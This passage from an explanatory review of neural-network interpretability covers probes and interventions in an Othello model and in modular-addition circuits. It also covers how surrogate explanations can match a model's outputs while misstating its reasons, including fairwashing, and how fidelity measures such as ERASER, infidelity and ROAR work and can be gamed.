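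A probe only shows that information is present, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's activity. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 2.72 without the change and 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The network therefore uses these directions to choose moves.

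This second step is essential. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello network whose activity also contained a linear representation of the board. Interventions showed that this network didn't use the representation to choose moves, although a four-layer version did.

Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting it for a flipped disc reduced the average error against the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. They also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain all its move predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty.

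An explanation in ready-made concepts risks a false negative here. A researcher who searched for "black" with a linear probe could have reported that the network had no clear representation of the board, when it had one for every square. Ordinary words could describe that representation, but choosing the right ones required guessing which player's point of view the network used to represent the board.

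### A familiar task by an unfamiliar method

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Most people would add the two numbers and subtract the modulus (12 on a clock) if the total is too large. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with a modulus of 113. They gave it 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

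The network used trigonometry. For two input numbers a and b, its method has four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, wa or wb, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines them with the standard identities to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
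3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would in principle be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, those scores are 5 and about −2.

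Nanda and colleagues noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activity, then intervened to check that the network depended on them. When they kept only the part of the MLP's activity that lay along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by half. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability.

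This is unusually strong evidence, but it comes from a tiny network on one artificial task, and even on that task the method varies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with different settings and found a second method, called "pizza", in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding the two angles as in the original "clock" method. Both methods can occur in the same network.

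McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on a circle, and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. They found this pattern in networks of one to four layers. If they are right, the description in terms of overlapping groups is less detailed than "it adds angles" but true of many more networks.

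Later papers report the same kind of structure. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. The researchers confirmed that the models relied on five wave components of the MLP's activity by keeping only those components in one test and removing only those components in another. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) claims that general language models use this kind of structure for ordinary addition.

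This network never calculates an ordinary total and then subtracts 113, so "the network adds the two numbers and takes the remainder" is false as an account of the mechanism if it means the steps people learn at school. The description still correctly predicts nearly every output. An explanation limited to everyday arithmetical concepts can therefore describe the network's results but not how it produces them.

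### Cases where the expectation held

Surprising cases are more likely to attract attention, and none of this work measures how often a network's features match people's expectations. Several of the same studies contain evidence that they sometimes do. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks altered the markers and borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. This shows that a network can learn the genuine sign, but not how much the original classifiers relied on it.

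Better data and a narrower input may help. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to pick out the lungs and another to classify the disease. Their heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important. This match is weak evidence by itself, and they also found signs of bias in their data.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data directly, using networks that are each built to detect one kind of spurious signal. The tests found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. A network trained on those three could not have used sharpness or contrast as a shortcut, but it could have used a signal that none of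 the detectors was built to find.

The Othello network also kept track of the board and used that information, as an optimist would have predicted. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which repeat as months do. After the work on modular addition, a researcher might well have expected Llama to use rotation.

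## Explanations that match the outputs but not the reasons

A surrogate model can predict a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them, because it is trained only to match those outputs. The everyday description of modular addition can be wrong in the same way.

### How researchers train and score a surrogate

To build a surrogate for the invented X-ray classifier, a researcher would run the classifier on a set of images and record its decisions. She would then fit a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to those decisions instead of to the correct diagnoses. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives the usual formula for output agreement, which it calls fidelity:

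agreement = (number of test inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Here f is the network and g is the surrogate. When the outputs are probabilities, researchers instead measure how far apart the two models' predictions are. For example, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores a surrogate for a single input by generating 50,000 artificial inputs near that input and computing the root-mean-square difference between the two models' predictions.

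A surrogate also has to be simple enough to read, which limits how closely it can match the network. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that this trade-off becomes easier when the surrogate only has to match the network in a small region. An agreement score therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

If the researcher describes each X-ray only by its clinical findings, the surrogate can use the lesion but not the hospital tag. The rule that best matches the classifier's outputs is then "disease if lesion".

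| Lesion | Tag | Classifier | "Disease if lesion" | Share in the data | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | disease | disease | 47.5% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | no disease | no disease | 47.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | no disease | disease | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | disease | no disease | 2.5% | 25% |

The rule agrees with the classifier on the first two rows, which make up 95% of the data. But the lesion never determines the classifier's decision, so the rule gives the wrong reason even where the outputs match. The researcher might attribute the disagreement on the other 5% to simplification.

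Suppose the hospital moves the classifier to a region where healthy and sick patients are equally likely to have a tag on their X-rays. The lesion and tag become independent, and each row makes up 25% of the images. Agreement falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin would give, even though neither the classifier nor the rule has changed.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong feature

Even 100% agreement would not be enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model on every input while using a different feature:

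1. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. The first follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and the second always equals the first.
2. The model outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
4. Since x₁ = x₂ on every input that occurs, the two outputs are always the same.

If people object to the use of x₂ but not x₁, the explanation hides what they would object to. Models with the same predictions can reason differently. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the same point about surrogates that perform almost identically to the original model.

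The proof uses perfectly correlated features, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a bound for less extreme cases. Let e be the share of inputs on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. Let r be the share on which the model disagrees with the best alternative model that leaves out the objectionable features. Let a be the extra disagreement from leaving those features out of an explanation of the alternative model. Then some explanation without the objectionable features disagrees with the original model on at most e + 2r + a of inputs. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 0, that explanation agrees with the model on at least 95% of inputs. The danger of a misleading explanation is therefore greatest when other features can stand in for the objectionable one, as a postcode may for race.

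A surrogate can also give the wrong reasons without anyone intending it. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African American led to a higher score after controlling for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker object in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that ProPublica's model assumed that scores depend linearly on age.

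To check this, they looked at the lowest raw score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests, so they should lie on a straight line if the score depends linearly on age. They lay on a curve instead. In their reconstruction, the general score falls by 0.056 for each year of age up to about 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. After subtracting this curve, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race.

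This doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. COMPAS uses 137 variables, many of them missing from the public data, and a surrogate can use any available feature that correlates with a missing one. Rudin and colleagues reconstructed the score themselves, and they acknowledge that only its designers can verify the result. But the dispute shows that a plausible surrogate can rely on race when the score itself may depend on something else.

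### Trust in a model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether misleading explanations could persuade people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 some familiarity. The students marked which of 37 features, taken from records of about 32,000 defendants in US state courts, a model should use or leave out. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out, while previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court were the most popular to include.

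The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two popular features. It was 83.28% accurate on held-out cases. Students could inspect its actual mechanism because it was a readable list of nested rules. One of its rules classified a defendant as risky if he was an African American man who paid no rent.

They also built three rule lists to explain this model, all with similarly high agreement. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model itself or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

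| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, earlier jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of those four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with earlier jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Differences in agreement can't explain these results, since the explanation with the highest agreement produced almost the same distrust as the model itself. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. But the explanation that led them to the right verdict was also partly false, because it included two criminal-record features that the model did not use.

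The researchers had warned participants that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A user who understood the warning would know that a rule list that omitted race could describe a model that used it. But most participants who saw such a list still trusted the model, so a general warning may not be enough to protect people.

The 41 participants were split across four conditions, so each group averaged about ten people, and a single answer could move a percentage by about ten points. The difference between 10% and 70% is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. All the participants were students, and they judged one model for one task. They had also recently considered which features to exclude, and this may have drawn their attention to race and gender.

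The remaining six students could query the model through MUSE, the program that Lakkaraju and Bastani had adapted to build the explanations. They could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well querying works. Querying also depends on asking the right question, and few people would think to ask about a hospital tag, which is a less obvious thing to check than race.

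### Concealing a model's reasons on purpose

*Fairwashing* examines how a company could use a surrogate to defend an unfair model. It measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, a difference of 20 percentage points. A surrogate could change 7% of the decisions about men from approval to refusal, and 7% of those about women from refusal to approval. It would then approve 63% of men and 57% of women, reducing the difference to six points while still agreeing with the model on 93% of applicants.

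A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), tested the idea on several datasets and types of model, using surrogates that had to be at least 50% less unfair than the original model. Their outputs still closely matched the original's, only slightly less than those of ordinary surrogates. An auditor who checked only output agreement could therefore approve a misleading explanation.

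The deception can also be in the model instead of the surrogate. LIME and similar methods alter an input many times and fit a simple model, the surrogate, to the resulting outputs. Many of the altered inputs don't resemble real data, so a model that can detect them could give fair outputs on them while discriminating against real applicants. The surrogate might then describe the model's behaviour on the altered inputs accurately but be wrong about how it treats real applicants. Attributions can also mislead in a related way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that someone can alter an input so that its heat map changes drastically while the model's output stays the same.

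### Matching the network and matching the data

A surrogate that matches a network's outputs may still be poor at predicting the quantity the network was trained to predict. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025, revised 2026) compares a network with two linear models, one trained to imitate the network and one trained directly on the data. In the scores below, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

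On medical insurance data, the surrogate matched the network with a score of 0.92. At predicting actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the directly trained linear model 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67. The high agreement score did not show that the surrogate had lost the network's advantage over a simple model. Eshbaugh reports that this happened in several cases, but the insurance data is the only one of the paper's three datasets where a surrogate did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same data, this can happen only when the network's errors partly follow a linear pattern, so the result may depend on how well this network was trained.

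Another experiment in the paper used a network trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and then tested on the extremes. The surrogate's agreement with the network was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the highest 10% of incomes, even though the surrogate predicted house values less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately at the top.

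A surrogate can be wrong about the world and still explain a network well, because a faithful account of a poor network includes its mistakes. It is probably more dangerous to assume that a surrogate explains a network well because it is right about the world. If a lesion always meant disease in the X-ray example, the rule "disease if lesion" would be right about every patient, while the classifier would be right about 95% of them. Once the lesion and tag became independent, the rule would still always be right, but the classifier would be right only half the time. A doctor who accepted the rule as an explanation would credit the classifier with medical knowledge it doesn't have.

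### When output agreement is enough

Some users need only a simpler way to predict a model's outputs. *Petal-X* (2024) builds linear surrogates for SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk model, to help doctors discuss risk with patients. It evaluates the surrogates by how closely their ranking of patients matches SCORE2's, and compares them with the graphical charts already in use. The surrogates performed well enough by that standard. This comparison is appropriate for someone who wants to estimate the score from a simple picture.

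*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate that answers a stated set of questions, and says researchers should also state how they measure errors in the answers. For example, output agreement on similar patients directly answers the question of what the classifier will decide about patients like these, but it may provide no evidence about what the classifier would decide if someone erased the tag. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report the inputs on which they measured agreement and flag regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable.

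Surrogates can also recover the right features. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained readable models to imitate risk scores, including scores from a known formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. The formula gave weights of 3, 1 and 1 to three circumstances. From data with 40 features, the surrogate recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

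They also trained a surrogate to imitate a Chicago police score, using 16 available features. The surrogate gave importance to the eight that the police said they used, but not to the other eight, which included race and sex. This is encouraging, though it relies partly on the police's own description. Unlike audits that check one or two suspected features, this method lets the researcher include everything in the dataset without knowing which feature will matter.

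These successes depend on having the right data and a suitable kind of surrogate. When Tan and colleagues imitated COMPAS, even their more complex models were typically off by about two points on its ten-point scale. They compared the surrogate's errors with those of a separate model that predicted whether defendants reoffended. The errors were weakly positively correlated, which suggests that the data lacked features that COMPAS used and that helped predict reoffending.

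A stronger test changes the inputs so that correlated features no longer always appear together. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, train surrogates to agree with a model even after whichever permitted change most reduces their agreement. In the X-ray example, suppose the permitted changes are to add or remove either the lesion or the tag. On every image where "disease if lesion" agrees with the classifier, adding or removing the tag makes them disagree. The rule's worst-case agreement is therefore 0%, while "disease if tag" still scores 100%.

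They also prove that good agreement on shifted inputs is evidence about reasons, because it limits how wrong the surrogate can be about each feature's separate effect, at least for changes of the permitted size. Suppose a model and a surrogate output numbers that differ by at most ε on average, even after the worst permitted change to the input. When one feature changes by a permitted amount, the resulting changes in the two outputs differ by at most 2ε on average, because the gaps before and after the change each contribute at most ε.

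Lakkaraju and colleagues tested several explanation methods on bail cases from two states, student records from two school districts and patient records from two California counties. They built each explanation of a neural network using data from one place, then measured how closely it matched the network's outputs for that place and for the other.

| Method | Bail: original → shifted | School: original → shifted | Health: original → shifted |
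|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| Several rule sets trained for shifted inputs | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

They then replaced the network with readable models to compare the explanations with the actual rules. On the bail data, their rule sets for shifted inputs shared about 6.2 rules with a readable model, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. Shared rules are more direct evidence of fidelity than matching outputs alone. But the method can only vary the features in the data, so it would miss the X-ray classifier's tag if nobody had recorded it.

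Similar problems arise when researchers simplify part of a network instead of replacing all of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets. They took the 32-dimensional activity that determines where one attention head attends and reduced it to four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

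How closely a simplification matches the original model also depends on the choice of shifted inputs. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, in which the head attended only to the position with the highest score. This version closely matched the original on new bracket patterns, but not on brackets nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

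## Testing fidelity by changing the input

Most automatic tests of fidelity change the input and run the model again. If an explanation gives the hospital tag as the reason for a diagnosis, a researcher can erase the tag from the X-ray and see whether the score falls. On ordinary X-rays, an explanation based on the lesion and one based on the tag match the model's output almost equally well. Erasing the tag creates an X-ray for which the two explanations predict different scores.

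### Removing the marked part, or keeping only that

The two best-known measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Agreement with those markings measures plausibility. To test fidelity, they went back to the model:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(R alone)

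Here x is the whole input, R is the rationale, and s is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for x. DeYoung and colleagues call the second measure "sufficiency", but lower values are better, so "gap" is a clearer name.

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the marked words. If it does, removing them should make the model much less confident. The sufficiency gap tests whether the marked words are enough by themselves. If they are, the model should be about as confident given only those words.

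The invented classifier's score, L + 3T, is 4 for an X-ray with both a lesion and a tag. We can use this score in place of the probability.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lesion | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| tag | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Both measures correctly favour the tag. They must agree here because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so the two numbers in each row always add up to 4.

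Despite its name, comprehensiveness doesn't show that a rationale is complete. If a classifier gave a score of 3 when the lesion and the tag were both present and 0 otherwise, removing the lesion would lower the score to 0. The rationale "lesion" would get the highest possible comprehensiveness even though it omits the tag. Its sufficiency gap would also be 3, which would show that the lesion alone doesn't produce the score.

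An attribution has no fixed boundary between marked and unmarked words, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also tested a random ranking for comparison, because the size of the scores depends on the model. The table below gives the results for film reviews. Its second column shows how well each ranking matches human markings, where 1 is a perfect match.

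| Attribution method | Match with human markings | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random ranking | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word, matched the human markings best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, not counting the random ranking. LIME matched the human markings only slightly better than the random ranking did, but it did best on both tests of fidelity.

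### Predicting the size of the effect

An attribution claims more than a rationale does, because it gives amounts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, test those amounts. They draw changes I at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses, subtract each from the input, and compare the predicted effect with the real one:

infidelity = average of ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

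Here φ is the attribution, and I·φ is the fall in output that it predicts. The square brackets contain the actual fall, and an infidelity of 0 means that the predictions are perfect.

Suppose one attribution gives the lesion 1 and the tag 3. It correctly predicts the result of erasing either one, so its infidelity is 0. A second attribution gives the lesion 4 and the tag 0. It predicts a fall of 4 when the researcher erases the lesion, but the real fall is 1. It predicts no fall when the researcher erases the tag, but the real fall is 3. Its infidelity is (9 + 9) ÷ 2 = 9. But if the researcher only erases both features together, the real fall is 4, which both attributions predict, so both have an infidelity of 0.

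Yeh and colleagues prove that several established attribution methods each achieve the best possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. For erasing one feature at a time, it is the occlusion score, which records how far the output falls when each feature is erased. For random groups of features drawn in a certain way, it is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Infidelity can therefore be used to choose among these methods only after someone decides which changes to the input matter.

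For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest erasing whole squares, since the neighbours of a single erased pixel give away most of what it contained.

### Redundant reasons

If the classifier's score were instead s = 3 max(L, T), it would be 3 when at least one feature is present and 0 when neither is. On the same X-ray, erasing only the lesion or only the tag would leave the score at 3, and erasing both would lower it to 0.

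The comprehensiveness of both "lesion" and "tag" is 0, because removing either one alone doesn't change the diagnosis. The sufficiency gap is also 0 for both, the best possible result, because either feature is enough for the diagnosis. Both measures are correct, but a researcher who only removed features one at a time would conclude that the classifier ignored both. Measuring infidelity with single erasures would lead to the same mistake, because the best attribution gives 0 to each feature.

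Erasing the features together exposes the error, but trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty features have more than a million. Also, no attribution can describe this classifier exactly, whatever the researcher erases. If the three possible erasures count equally, the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives 1 to each feature. It predicts a fall of 1 for erasing either feature alone and 2 for erasing both, but the actual falls are 0 and 3.

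One useful score for the pair is s(both) − s(lesion only) − s(tag only) + s(neither). It is 0 for the original classifier and −3 for this one, where the negative value means that the two features overlap. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, applied this kind of interaction score to models that choose among options described in text. The scores detected redundant evidence even when the interface rounded the model's probabilities to two decimals. Brom also found that a model's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to the fidelity of its explanation, with a rank correlation of at most 0.38 in either direction.

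### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey looks like nothing a classifier saw in training. If the classifier fails on it, the missing pixels may have been important, or the classifier may not cope with grey patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar input matters. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

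Their solution is ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

Hooker and colleagues repeated this for several shares of pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks each time. Three popular methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking at every share, although these methods had seemed to work in tests without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

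Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, because of retraining, the network they test is not the one that the attributions explain. But they argue that if accuracy falls when the marked pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR as one of its tests, describes it as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

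The X-ray classifier shows that retraining can favor the wrong explanation. Suppose again that a lesion always means disease, and that the original classifier, which relies on the tag, is correct for 95% of patients. If a researcher erases the tag from every image and retrains, the new classifier has to learn the lesion, and its accuracy rises to 100%. If she erases the lesion instead, the new classifier learns the tag, and its accuracy stays at 95%. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as better, so the explanation "lesion" scores better than "tag", even though the original classifier based every diagnosis on the tag.

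Redundancy is also a problem because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove several different fractions of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of a heat map. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, neither of which used the network. A retrained network was still 71.0% accurate after they deleted scattered pixels, but 28.2% accurate after they deleted a single random rectangle. A rectangle removes whole parts of the bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surroundings.

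They then blurred existing heat maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. But it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults, though some of the differences were small. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' advantage may come from removing blocks.

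According to *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), Hase and co-authors proposed another remedy, in which developers add randomly masked copies of the training examples from the start. The finished model has then already been trained on inputs with gaps. This avoids the main objection to ROAR, because the model being tested is the one people will use. But it only helps people who control the training, and an auditor who receives a finished model usually doesn't.

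### Randomising the network

Another check changes the network instead of the input. Adebayo and co-authors randomised a network's weights or the labels in its training data and measured how much the explanations changed. If a heat map looks the same after the weights have been replaced with random numbers, it can hardly describe what the network had learned. This check detects methods that only trace the edges in a picture. It also detects explanations that never change, which Yeh and colleagues point out get the best possible score for stability under small changes to the input.

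However, passing the check is only weak evidence that a method is correct. Suppose the score changes from L + 3T to 3L + T. The correct attribution changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1). If a method always swaps the two values, its attribution changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3). That change is just as large, so the method also passes.

Failing the randomisation check isn't conclusive either. For example, a method might measure the effect of painting each pixel black in an image of a white digit on a black background. Painting a black pixel black does nothing, whatever the weights are, so the method can mark only the digit, before and after randomisation. The two maps may look much alike even though both are accurate. The result also depends on how the researcher compares maps, since two maps can cover the same region but give its pixels quite different numbers. The check is most useful for rejecting a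 method when randomising the weights would have to change an accurate map.

### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed how to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations. They trained a detector to tell whole reviews from two easily recognised kinds of fragment: reviews missing the words an explanation marks as most important, and those words alone. They then wrapped the detector around an existing classifier. For a whole review, the wrapped model returns the original classifier's answer. It gives the class that classifier predicted a probability of 0 when the detector recognises a review without its marked words, and 1 when it recognises the marked words alone.

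On whole reviews, the model's predictions and explanations stay the same, but the scores change. Each rationale here is the top 10% of words.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored higher than any real method did without it. The sufficiency scores changed much less because they had little room to improve. The original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it received only the marked words.

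The measure uses a model's behaviour on fragments as evidence about whole reviews, and the wrapper breaks the link between the two. The new scores may correctly describe the wrapped model as a different model, since it does collapse when the marked words are missing, but they don't show how it treats whole reviews. A company that reports a fidelity score for its own model could exploit this. Even when nobody intends to deceive, two models that behave identically on every real review can get very different scores, which makes comparisons between models risky. Comparing several explanations of one fixed model is safer, though the effect of blurring shows that this can also mislead.

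Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a measure intended to catch explanations that encode the label in their choice of marked words. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and tests whether the evaluator can recover the right label from the marked words. They found that simple encoding schemes could get the best possible score. For example, an extractor might mark a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Such schemes resemble the Trojan explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg had described.

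### Planting the right answer

All of these measures would be easier to judge if researchers knew the correct explanation in advance. One way to know it is to plant a feature. For example, a researcher might add a meaningless word to all the positive reviews in a training set, train a classifier, and check whether the explanations mark the word. Brom cites work by Bastings and co-authors that used such planted shortcuts as ground truth for text. The coloured squares that Bang and colleagues added to pictures of digits served a similar purpose.

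Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it, or that it uses nothing else. In an experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12, or 75% of the features, were removed. They took this as evidence that tests without retraining can give a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

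The formula for their data allows another reading:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on the sign of z, and a is zero for the 12 uninformative features. But all 16 features also contain the noise η, which is about ten times as strong as the signal. A fitted model will generally use the 12 features to estimate this noise and subtract it. If a researcher removes them without refitting, much of the noise stays in the prediction. The drop in accuracy therefore probably showed that the model depended on those features. The ranking was wrong about which features carry information about the label, but the model used more than the four informative ones.

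Researchers can reliably judge explanations against a planted feature only after an intervention has confirmed that the network responds to it. Bang and colleagues checked this by testing their network on digits with random colours. Even then, the researcher may not know what other features the network uses, so an explanation that marks the planted feature could still miss others.

### Measures that disagree

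In *Navigating Disagreement*, Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, the sufficiency gap and infidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, all present in the input, and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three attributions, using each one's two highest-ranked features to compute comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, and single-feature removals to compute infidelity.

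| Attribution | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of removing any single feature. But features 3 and 4, which seem the least important when removed singly, lower the score by 19 when removed together. They partly substitute for each other, as the lesion and the tag did in the classifier with 3 max(L, T). A researcher could make any of the three attributions look the most faithful by choosing which one measure to report.

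Shanklin and colleagues break such measures down into three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the researcher runs the model, such as the input without the marked features.
- The assessment is what counts as a good result on each one. For comprehensiveness it is a large fall in the score, and for infidelity it is a fall of the predicted size.
- The aggregation is how the results combine into one number, usually by averaging.

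They rewrite eight existing measures in this form. ROAR doesn't fit, since it changes the model as well as the input.

They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. As Jacovi and Goldberg had argued, a highlight alone doesn't specify a claim about the model, and comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap test different readings of it. On this view, researchers shouldn't look for one correct measure but should justify each choice by how people will use the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise suggests that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

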